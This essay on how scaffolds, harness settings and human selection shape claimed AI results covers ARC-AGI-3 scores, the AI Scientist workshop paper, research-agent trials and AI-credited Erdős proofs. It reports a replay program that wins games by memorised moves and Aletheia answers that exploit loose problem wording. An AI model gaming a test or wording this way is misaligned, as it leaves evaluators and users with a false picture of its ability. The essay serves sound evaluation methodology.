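Claude Fable 5 could draw on what it already knew about FireRed. To avoid this problem, ARC-AGI-3 uses small video games that resemble no existing game and come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released it in March 2026. The foundation wanted to measure what models can do without special preparation, so it initially kept results obtained with scaffolds off its official leaderboard. By September it was publishing two official scores for the same model, and those for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra differed by 37 points.

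### How the benchmark scores a game

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a square, and nothing changes until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and players have to work out both the rules and the goal. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing companies' models, and 55 fully private games for a prize competition.

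The score depends on how many actions a model needs. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. If h is this baseline and a is the model's number of actions, the model's score for the level is

S = (h/a)².

Suppose the baseline is 10 actions. A model that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The last case is the foundation's example, but it would not occur in an official test, because those stop a model at five times the human median. A completed level therefore scores at least about 4%. The foundation squares the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions because it considers 50% too generous for a model that needs twice as many actions as a person. It also limits the extra credit for beating the baseline, though the limit for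 a level is 132% in its formula and 115% in its explanation.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

At launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. If every game had five levels, a model could score 0.50% by completing only the first level, at human speed, in about four of the 55 games.

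The foundation contrasts these scores with the 100% of games that people can solve, but a game qualified if at least two of its ten testers finished it. The baseline leaves out people who failed a level, so a score of 100% represents a typical successful player. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### Two kinds of overfitting

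The foundation wanted to exclude two kinds of human adaptation from its official scores. Task-specific overfitting occurs when someone who knows the public games builds or trains an agent and tests it on those same games. Domain-specific overfitting occurs when someone prepares an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for instance by training it on thousands of imitations or writing suitable strategies into its scaffold. Such an agent may do well on new games, but it relies on knowledge that people built in about this kind of game.

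To demonstrate the first kind, the foundation released a program that replays moves recorded from human players. The games respond to the same moves in the same way every time, so the program can win without reading the screen or learning anything. The foundation says the program scores 100% on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a list of mostly self-reported results, includes what appears to be the same program under the name "Human Intelligence Harness", with a score of 95.3%. Memorised button presses could also win Atari games until researchers added sticky actions.

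The foundation therefore decided never to put public-game scores on its official leaderboard. For that leaderboard, it would test every model without a scaffold and with the same short prompt, which began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It wanted each model to start like a person who walks into the testing centre knowing nothing about the games. In Chollet's terms, the test was meant to measure developer-aware generalization. The foundation argued that a truly general system would not need people to build it a special aid for each new kind of task.

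### The scaffold from Duke

The foundation also had some experimental evidence. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build general scaffolds using three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the full public set, which the builders had not seen. One scaffold, from a team at Duke University, let the model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves and observations, because a few dozen grids can fill a model's working memory.

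With this scaffold, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. The foundation concluded that models could read the grids well enough, since Opus 4.6 could nearly match the human baseline on TR87 with the right help. This seems right. The foundation also concluded that engineered scaffolds are a poor measure of progress because gains on games the builders have seen do not carry over to unseen ones.

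The second conclusion is too strong. TR87 was not one of the three development games, so the 97.1% is a success on a held-out task. The scaffold therefore carried over to one new game and failed on another. The community leaderboard lists an agent by the same Duke team, apparently using the same method, at 50.2% on the 25 public games. Even if the agent scored 100% on all three development games, it must have averaged at least about 43% on the other 22. The 50.2% score is self-reported, and the team may have improved the agent after seeing more games, but the result suggests that a tool for searching one's own history is useful well beyond the games it was built on.

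By the end of July 2026, the leaderboard listed three scaffolds that scored 99% or more on the public games. Two of them had the model write a program that simulated the game, check it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Continual Harness, the self-revising scaffold from the Pokémon experiments, scored 20.5%.

These scores are hard to interpret because anyone can study the public games while designing a scaffold. Some scores are also selected from more than one run. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 first, reran every game that scored below 80 with the stronger Fable 5, and kept the higher score for each game. They set this rule in advance and disclose it, but such reruns can only raise the total. The 99% is reasonable as a claim about the best achievable score on the public games, but it is weak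 evidence of how the scaffold would do on new ones.

### Two settings and a threefold gain

Official scores stayed low through the spring. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. OpenAI was still puzzled that the score was so low, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI staff reviewed the model's attempts and concluded that the program running the test caused much of the trouble.

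Although the foundation described its test as having no harness, a program still had to show the model each grid and pass on its reply. The program also determined what the model could remember. After every action, it discarded the private reasoning that GPT-5.6 Sol produces before answering. The model could still see its past moves and its brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. The program also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 squares, so at most about forty fit within that limit.

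OpenAI changed both things, using features of its API, the interface through which outside programs send requests to a model. Retained reasoning carries the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next. Compaction summarises a conversation that has grown too long, so the model doesn't lose the beginning entirely. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

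OpenAI was testing its own model and found the settings by studying failures on the public games. By a strict definition, this is human adaptation, but a very mild kind. Two switches have only four combinations, so by Arora and Zhang's measure the choice can carry very little information about 25 particular games. OpenAI also did not invent the settings for the benchmark, since it uses both in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex.

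Chollet largely accepted the point. In a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out scaffolds that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He considered general API settings fair if they were open to all users and had not been developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that companies might then compete under different settings, but accepted this if they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

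This exclusion is narrower than the one in the foundation's paper, which had warned that even a person's choice of tools for a scaffold could artificially raise the score. The foundation had also adjusted its own test by rewording the default prompt to invite models to carry information forward, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a thread announcing a score of 1.5%.

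### GPT-6 Astra under two conditions

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the foundation's own minimal set-up, in which the model decides what to write in notes it keeps throughout a game. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the model's developer designed, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

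| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline figures, 62.7% for the Standard harness and 99.9% for the Provider Adapter, are each the best of six runs. Picking the best run makes little difference for the adapter, whose six scores average 98.3%. Under the Standard harness, more reasoning generally helped, although the model did better with none than with a little. The foundation runs each configuration only once, so that exception could be partly chance. The adapter was cheaper at every level of reasoning effort. Its runs cost about $17,000 to $23,000, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 under the Standard harness.

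In the bottom row, where reasoning effort was set to none, the adapter still raised the score by more than 61 points. A model on that setting should have little private reasoning to retain, so much of the gain probably came from keeping a better record of what it had seen and done. The Duke scaffold provided roughly the same kind of record.

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected efficiency to remain a weakness of AI even after models learned to finish the games. It reports that brute-force methods are still inefficient, but that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules. The foundation called Astra's result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was an artificial general intelligence, noting that the games, unlike most of the real world,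 have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Comparisons that mixed the conditions

Many readers learned of Astra's result through a comparison of its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the foundation's minimal set-up. TNW pointed this out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on the minimal set-up, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8% in under two months. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reported the two conditions separately from the start.

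TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games in July, while Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games with the same kind of memory. Even allowing for the different games, most of that difference must come from the model.

TNW also reports that OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6% in the draft sent to journalists and 99.99% in the published version. The draft figure matches the score at maximum effort in the foundation's table, and the published figure was probably meant to be the score at high effort. If so, somebody replaced the score from the most powerful setting with the best score from any setting. The change raised the reported score by only about one point, but readers could not have known that someone had chosen between settings.

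The Decoder's headline in July compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI had measured the first figure itself, on the public games and with both memory settings. The ARC Prize Foundation measured the second on the semi-private games, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Because the games, memory settings and testers differed, the scores don't show which model was better.

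The foundation's own summary table can mislead in the same way. ARC Prize's *Results* has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, which lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%. The foundation promised in September to label each condition clearly, and its detailed pages do, but someone who copies two numbers from this column can easily repeat the error.

### Which set of games is harder?

Whether a public score can substitute for a semi-private one depends partly on which games are harder, and the foundation has given opposite answers. Its April paper describes the public games as "materially easier" than the private ones for both people and AI. A version of ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* written after Astra's release describes the public games as harder and says to expect higher scores on the semi-private set.

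The foundation does not explain the change. Most likely, the paper described how the designers intended the two sets to differ, while the policy reflects how later models performed on them. The order of difficulty may also depend on the model. In the official test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. A weak model earns most of its points on opening levels, so its scores mainly reflect which set has the easier openings, whereas a strong model completes nearly every opening level and loses points later in the game. The policy may also contain a mistake.

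Whether the public games are easier or harder affects how people should look for overfitting. If they are easier, even a system that was not tuned to them would be expected to score higher on them. A higher public score is a warning sign of tuning if the public games are harder. The policy treats public and semi-private scores as consistent when they are within 15 percentage points of each other, so moderate overfitting could go unnoticed in either case.

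### The results of December 4

By November, several models were close to the maximum. The foundation's table gives 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The foundation announced the results of its yearly competition on December 4, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports Standard scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively.

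Fable 5.2 led under the Standard harness with 81.2%, so its 97.72% in the foundation's table is presumably a Provider Adapter score. If so, OpenAI's model is slightly ahead when each model uses its own memory features, while Anthropic's is well ahead when both have to rely on notes. Anyone choosing between the models based on this benchmark would need to know which condition is closer to how they will use them.

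In the competition itself, entrants could prepare for ARC-AGI-3 as much as they liked, but their systems had to run without internet access, which ruled out calling the large commercial models. The final test used the fully private games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open-source model on a single graphics card. Its agents tried short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable scripts. One selected ARC-AGI-3 submission switched after six hours to weights that had received extra training by reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to many such choices together.

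These entries are domain-specific by the foundation's definition, and they are good examples of a properly tested ceiling claim. Tufa Labs' score cannot come from memorised games, but it reflects a great deal of human thought about what ARC-AGI-3 games are like. It is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% under the Standard harness. The comparison is rough because the two systems played different sets of games, but it suggests how much skilled preparation for one kind of task can make up for a weaker model.

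Alexis Fox and co-authors, the Duke team, won the first prize for papers for a method that lets a model search its full history with code. In April the foundation had cited the team's scaffold as evidence against scoring models with scaffolds. But it had also predicted that the best general ideas from scaffolds would end up in the companies' products, as step-by-step reasoning already had.

### Whether memory belongs to the system

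The case for counting a memory feature as part of the system is fairly strong. Human testers can remember their earlier thoughts from one move to the next, and the foundation's policy is to test people and AI by the same procedure as far as possible. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so removing it tests them under conditions few customers would use. And a feature that summarises any long conversation contains no advice about coloured grids, so it is closer to the office agent's notebook than to a search tool that returns only the three folders the test uses.

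The foundation still has good reasons to keep the Standard harness. It gives every model the same interface, so differences in score are less likely to come from how well each company has engineered memory. Outsiders can read the notes but not the reasoning state that the adapter preserves, so the notes make it easier to find out why a model succeeded. The foundation also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve these games using only notes it chooses to keep. This reason is weaker, because a person might also do badly if they could remember only what they had written down.

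On balance, a general memory feature is part of the system if the developer built it for other purposes, offers it to ordinary users and leaves it unchanged for the test. In that case, the 99.9% score supports the claim that Astra, as a product with its memory features on, performs unaided. It would not support that claim for Astra running in somebody else's software without those features, for which 62.7% is the better guide. Neither score measures the model alone, since the Standard harness also reflects human decisions about what a model may remember.

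The choice of harness does not rule out domain-specific overfitting during training. The ARC-AGI-3 format had been public for more than five months when OpenAI released Astra, long enough for a company to generate imitation games and train on them. The foundation believes that something similar happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of the benchmark. On ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour scheme.

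There is no comparable evidence about Astra. TNW does report that the research firm Artificial Analysis gave it the same score on a broad index of ability as the model it replaced. That is a little surprising after a jump from 7.8% to 62.7% on a test of general learning, but the index covers quite different tasks and might not reflect an improvement in exploring unfamiliar games. OpenAI could largely settle the question by disclosing whether it trained Astra on games of this kind. If it doesn't, testing Astra on new games in a different format would show how much of the skill carries over.

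## The AI Scientist and later research agents

A program can score an ARC-AGI-3 game because the game has fixed rules and a definite goal. Research papers have neither, so someone has to judge whether a paper is good. People can therefore contribute to a research agent's results just by reading everything it writes and selecting the best.

The best-known research agent is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with university researchers in Canada and Britain. It writes complete papers about machine learning. In 2025, reviewers for a conference workshop scored one of these papers above the acceptance threshold.

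### How the system produces a paper

The AI Scientist is a scaffold around ordinary commercial language models. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe two versions. The first needs a template, which is a working program written by people that trains a small model on a standard task. The second writes its own code, and people only have to give it a topic. Both go through four phases:

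1. **Ideas.** The system proposes research ideas and searches a database of published papers, dropping any idea that is too close to existing work.
2. **Experiments.** The template version carries out a plan of up to five experiments and tries to repair code that crashes. The other version builds a prototype, tunes its hyperparameters, runs the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. At each of these stages it tries many variants of the code, and a language model picks the best one to start the next stage.
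3. **Text.** The system fills in a blank conference paper section by section and looks up literature to cite.
4. **Review.** An Automated Reviewer, also a language model, writes five reviews and combines them into a decision.

For the workshop papers, the system could try 57 variants of the code per run, so its own choices among them could favor a result that was good only by chance. It partly guarded against this by repeating the chosen experiments with new random seeds.

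### The workshop trial

The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collected negative results and was part of ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe in *The AI Scientist-v2* how they prepared their submissions. They gave the template-free version the workshop's theme, and it produced about twenty ideas. They then changed the prompt to ask for applications in fields such as finance and public health, and got about twenty more. They picked three of the roughly forty ideas and ran the whole system several times on each with different seeds. Every completed run produced a full paper. They read the papers and submitted the best one for each idea.

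The team discloses all of this, but not how many runs each idea received, so readers don't know how many papers the three submissions were chosen from. It was probably a fair number, since the team credits three members with reading "many" generated papers to make the selection. One of those members also tailored the system to the workshop.

The workshop received 43 submissions, and its reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated but not which. They gave one of the three AI-generated papers scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.33, which placed it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored too low to be accepted. The organisers said that they would in all likelihood have accepted the first paper, but the team withdrew it, as agreed with them beforehand.

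The successful paper tested a way of training networks to handle new combinations of familiar parts and found that it didn't help. The reviewers liked the clear account of a failure and asked for more explanation and broader tests. Yamada and colleagues inspected the code and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. The reviewers seem not to have noticed this overlap, which could seriously distort the results.

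The choice of workshop probably helped too, because the workshop sought papers about failed ideas and the system's ideas often fail. According to Lu and colleagues, the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. The team judged that none of its three papers was good enough for the main conference.

### How much the selection contributed

Yamada and colleagues argue that their choices were not interventions in the research. Nobody edited the code, results, figures or text of the chosen papers. They compare themselves to a professor who looks over the work of many students and decides what is ready to submit. They also say they could have avoided choosing by sending every paper to the workshop, but did not want to.

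The first point is right, and it makes the AI Scientist quite different from the office agent, whose builders put their own knowledge into its prompt. The last point is weaker, because if the team had submitted every paper, human reviewers would still have had to separate the good ones from the bad.

The selection could have made a large difference. If each run has a probability q of producing an acceptable paper, the chance that k independent runs include at least one is

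1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If q is 10%, ten runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one paper worth submitting, so an attentive reader would usually find one even though most runs fail. There is some evidence that the team could recognise such a paper, because its members judged one of the three submissions good enough for a workshop, and the reviewers favoured the same one.

Three submissions are also too few to estimate a success rate. If each had a 30% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted 66% of the time. If each had the workshop's average chance of 70%, at most one would still be accepted 22% of the time.

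Yamada and colleagues state that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives review, not how often it would. The trial supports the claim that it can, at least for this workshop. Publicity about the later journal article went further. UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) says that the system can carry out research from beginning to end, "all without the assistance of humans". Sakana AI's announcement describes "the first fully AI-generated paper" to pass rigorous human peer review. That description is accurate about authorship but omits that people selected the paper.

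### What the journal version added

Lu and colleagues' account, published in *Nature* in March 2026, says that people "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage", and that without this filtering the same papers would have appeared among others, at a higher total cost. In the preprint, Yamada and colleagues said they looked for "overall coherence and scientific quality", while the *Nature* article lists fit with the workshop's topic, code that ran and correctly implemented the idea, and correct formatting. The second list sounds more like a check for defects, but checking whether code does what a paper describes is still skilled work that a reviewer or co-author would normally do.

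Lu and colleagues also offer evidence that doesn't depend on selecting the best papers. They had the system write papers with a series of language models released since 2023, and averaged the Automated Reviewer's scores over three or six papers per model. Newer models got higher scores, as did runs with more experiments. On average, papers from recent models came close to workshop standard.

This evidence is only as good as the Automated Reviewer. Lu and colleagues tested it on past ICLR submissions and found that it performed about as well as people, measured by

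balanced accuracy = 1 − (share of bad papers accepted + share of good papers rejected) / 2,

where the conference's own decision determines which papers count as good. The Automated Reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which its model can't have seen in training. Human reviewers scored 66% in an experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference, where two committees judged the same papers.

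However, the Automated Reviewer is more lenient than the human committees. It accepted 52% of the bad papers from 2025 and rejected 17% of good ones, whereas the committees accepted 17% of bad papers and rejected 52% of good ones. Accepting bad papers is the more serious mistake when judging a system that writes mostly weak ones. The upward trend may well be real, because a lenient reviewer can still rank papers correctly, but "close to workshop standard" is probably too generous.

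### Giving agents somebody else's research question

In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues called blind review perhaps the fairest test of the AI Scientist's work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, disagree because a developer can easily generate many papers, submit them, and report only the acceptances. Reviewers' verdicts are also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

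Kirgis and colleagues instead propose a "shadow evaluation". They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was about an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees and access to graphics processors.

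The team deliberately did not tailor the scaffold to these questions. It ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, and allowed itself only changes that would help with any machine-learning research. It also lists three human interventions during the runs: fixing a bug in OpenClaw, extending the deadline by a day, and asking the agents to rewrite their nearly unreadable drafts.

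The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including repairing rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their judgement was much worse. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried several alarms that didn't work, then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the required kind was possible. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agents' own review step rejected every draft, but they mostly responded by adding caveats. Both used less than half of their model budget and exceeded the page limit.

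The scaffold included some human adaptation. After pilot runs on the same two questions, Kirgis and colleagues turned on the model's reasoning and added instructions, such as a minimum time for exploration, to prevent the failures they had seen. This help would have slightly weakened a claim that the agents had worked unaided if they had succeeded, but since they failed, it makes the negative result a little more convincing.

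A bigger concern with a negative result is that a better scaffold or model might have succeeded (under-elicitation). To check, the team repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and showed most of the same weaknesses. But the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in this kind of research. The results also date from August 2026, a month before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

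The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself to runaway superintelligence. A mildly biased grader might give a 2 instead of a 3, but the specific complaints are harder to attribute to bias, since the agents' own reviews had raised many of them.

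These results are compatible with the workshop trial. In both studies, agents wrote papers on negative results that fell short of the standard of a leading conference. But the AI Scientist's team could choose among several runs and submit to a workshop that welcomed failures, while each agent in the other study had one main run on a question somebody else had set.

### Reporting the strength of the scaffold

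Kirgis and colleagues kept their scaffold general but did not measure how much a more demanding one would have helped. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, measured this for a narrower research task. Their agents had to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that answers questions about images. An agent had ten attempts per session. After each attempt, a fixed program trained the model on the chosen examples and returned its scores on eight tests.

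The team ran Claude Code, with Opus 4.7, under five scaffolds. The score for each session is that of its best attempt.

| Scaffold | What it gave or required | Average score | Attempts using a new type of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | The task alone | 33.7 | 27% |
| List of strategies | Optional suggestions | 33.8 | 43% |
| Research papers | Optional summaries of published methods | 33.6 | 38% |
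| Self-research | Evidence and a hypothesis before every change | 32.9 | 34% |
| Adapted papers | A published method turned into code every time | 34.0 | 67% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that "a weak scaffold produces plans while a strong scaffold produces valid data policies", where a data policy is a rule for choosing examples. When advice was optional, the agent often mentioned sophisticated methods in its notes but then only changed the proportions of the data sources. It implemented a published method when the scaffold required it to.

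Their scores show a smaller effect than this sentence suggests. Even with the open prompt, the agent produced policies that beat the best of ten random selections (32.5) and roughly matched published methods. The strictest scaffold raised the average score by only 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 0.8 across its sessions, and the other strict scaffold lowered the average. So scaffolding clearly changed what the agent tried, but the evidence that it improved the typical result is weak.

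The strictest scaffold also produced the best single session, at 34.9. According to the paper's abstract, the agent composed this policy "without human design input". People did not design the policy itself, but they required the agent to adapt published methods, made it rotate between categories of method, and banned a list of simple strategies. The score is also a development score, because the agent saw its results on the same eight tests after every attempt.

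Kang and colleagues recommend that researchers report results along a ladder of scaffold strength, ordered from weakest to strongest: an open instruction, a broad prompt, a list of skills, executable skill cards and a scripted pipeline. They argue that the lower rungs test whether an agent can discover a method, while the upper rungs test whether it can carry one out and adapt it. The AI Scientist is near the top of this ladder because it follows a fixed sequence of stages, and the OpenClaw agents are much lower.

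This is a good proposal, since a single score hides the difference. But the ladder measures only how much help the agent had, not whether people had fitted that help to the test. A scripted pipeline developed on other tasks can support an unaided claim better than a short prompt that somebody revised forty times on the test tasks. Researchers would need to report both how much help the agent had and whether it was fitted to the test.

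### Telling research from selection

Outsiders can rarely reconstruct this kind of information. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 research systems. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but the seeds or records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. They reported a method for checking that results were new for only 38% as well. Ding and colleagues call prompt and context engineering "the unlogged variable". They also looked at whether developers disclosed how they had selected results, but warn that their two coders agreed less often on this than on code availability.

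Released code lets other people rerun a system, but it doesn't show how many papers the developers discarded. Developers would first have to publish the number of ideas, runs and finished papers behind each submission to show that the system did the research, and that people didn't just find some research in its output. Yamada and colleagues give an approximate number of ideas but don't report the number of runs or finished papers.

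Developers could test how much human selection contributes by sending reviewers a mixture of papers that people had chosen and papers drawn at random from the same system's output, without saying which were which. Similar acceptance rates for the two groups would mean that selection contributed little. If reviewers accepted a third of the chosen papers but only one in thirty of the random ones, people contributed much of the result by finding the few good papers. The test would take dozens of papers, which would be an unfair burden on volunteer reviewers, so developers should pay experts to read them.

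Developers could also let the system choose which papers to submit. The AI Scientist already includes an Automated Reviewer, which its makers consider about as accurate as a human reviewer. The team chose the three workshop submissions itself, so the trial could not show whether the AI Scientist can recognise its own good papers. If the Automated Reviewer had chosen them under a rule fixed in advance, selection would have been part of the system, and the workshop's scores would have tested the whole process.

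## Mathematical results credited to AI

Many of the AI results of 2026 come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. The author writes the theorem as a formal statement and supplies a derivation, which a small checking program accepts only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on where the steps came from. If a mathematician supplied the key idea, discarded 300 failed attempts and published the 301st, the theorem would be just as true as if a model had proved it alone on the first try.

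Human adaptation has no bearing on whether a theorem holds, but it matters for judging who deserves credit for the proof and what the system would have done alone. If developers leave out the failures, readers can't tell how often the system succeeds. The one correct proof selected from 27 attempts is still correct, whereas the highest of 27 leaderboard ratings is partly luck. The proof misleads only readers who assume it is typical of the other 26 attempts.

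### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which of them are still open. In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave one of these problems to ChatGPT, which identified a published paper that already solved it. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used the model to look for more overlooked solutions.

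eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The model had found references that he hadn't known about, and "open" on his website meant only that he knew of no solution. Weil deleted the post.

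Sellke's wording was accurate, and nobody had tuned the model or hidden a prompt. But Weil's post credited the model with proving theorems when it had searched the literature. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "regurgitated" answers "as its own". That seems unfair, because the model had pointed Sawhney to the earlier paper. The search was also useful. AI tools later helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved, mostly by finding old results in this way.

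OpenAI was more careful the following May, when an internal model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a finite set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company published supporting remarks from several mathematicians, including Bloom. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model and adds that people substantially improved on it within weeks.

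### Aletheia and its failures

Google DeepMind gave a much more detailed account of its own attempt on the Erdős problems. Its agent, Aletheia, is a scaffold around Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons at length. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Aletheia writes a solution, checks it, corrects it and repeats the process, using web search to verify the theorems it cites.

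The team ran Aletheia on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. The agent's own checks narrowed the output to 212 candidate answers, and mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, usually by exploiting loose wording in the problem. Only 13 answered the intended question, and eight of those problems already had solutions in the literature. That left five apparently new answers, or 0.7% of the problems attempted.

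How successful Aletheia looks depends heavily on the choice of denominator. It produced five new results on open Erdős problems, but more than two-thirds of the answers that passed its own checks were wrong. Although it worked on each problem without human help, people had to read 200 answers to find the 13 good ones. For this reason, Google DeepMind called the whole exercise semi-autonomous.

The team also proposed labelling such results on two standard scales. The first describes the division of labour, with H for primarily human work, C for collaboration and A for essentially autonomous work. The second rates novelty from 0 (negligible) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough). The team rated a paper that calculated certain constants in arithmetic geometry A2, meaning autonomous and publishable, and claimed no results at levels 3 or 4. An outsider can check the three labour categories more easily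 than Lenat's 60/40 split for EURISKO, though they look cruder.

The letter gives little detail about what each side did, so the team added human-AI interaction cards. A card lists the important exchanges between the people and the model in order, with links to the full prompts and outputs. This helps with cases like one paper rated C2, on independent sets in graphs, where Aletheia proposed the overall strategy and the human authors turned it into a rigorous proof, though most readers would probably have guessed the reverse.

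### First Proof

Cards depend on developers reporting their own work honestly and in full. A group of mathematicians tried to reduce that dependence with First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own research, with answers that had never appeared online. *First Proof* (2026) says it aimed to find out how AI systems do "on their own, without an expert in the loop". The mathematicians posted the answers in encrypted form and released them a week later. The problems were therefore new to both the systems and their developers, as Chollet recommends.

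The first batch, in February 2026, did not show how much people had helped, because the organisers set no rules on how to use the problems and graded no answers. OpenAI said that its staff had given its internal model no proof ideas but had helped in other ways. They sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts, asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented on them, and passed material between it and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems, they also chose the best of a few attempts themselves. OpenAI thought that at least five of its ten answers were probably correct, having first thought six were.

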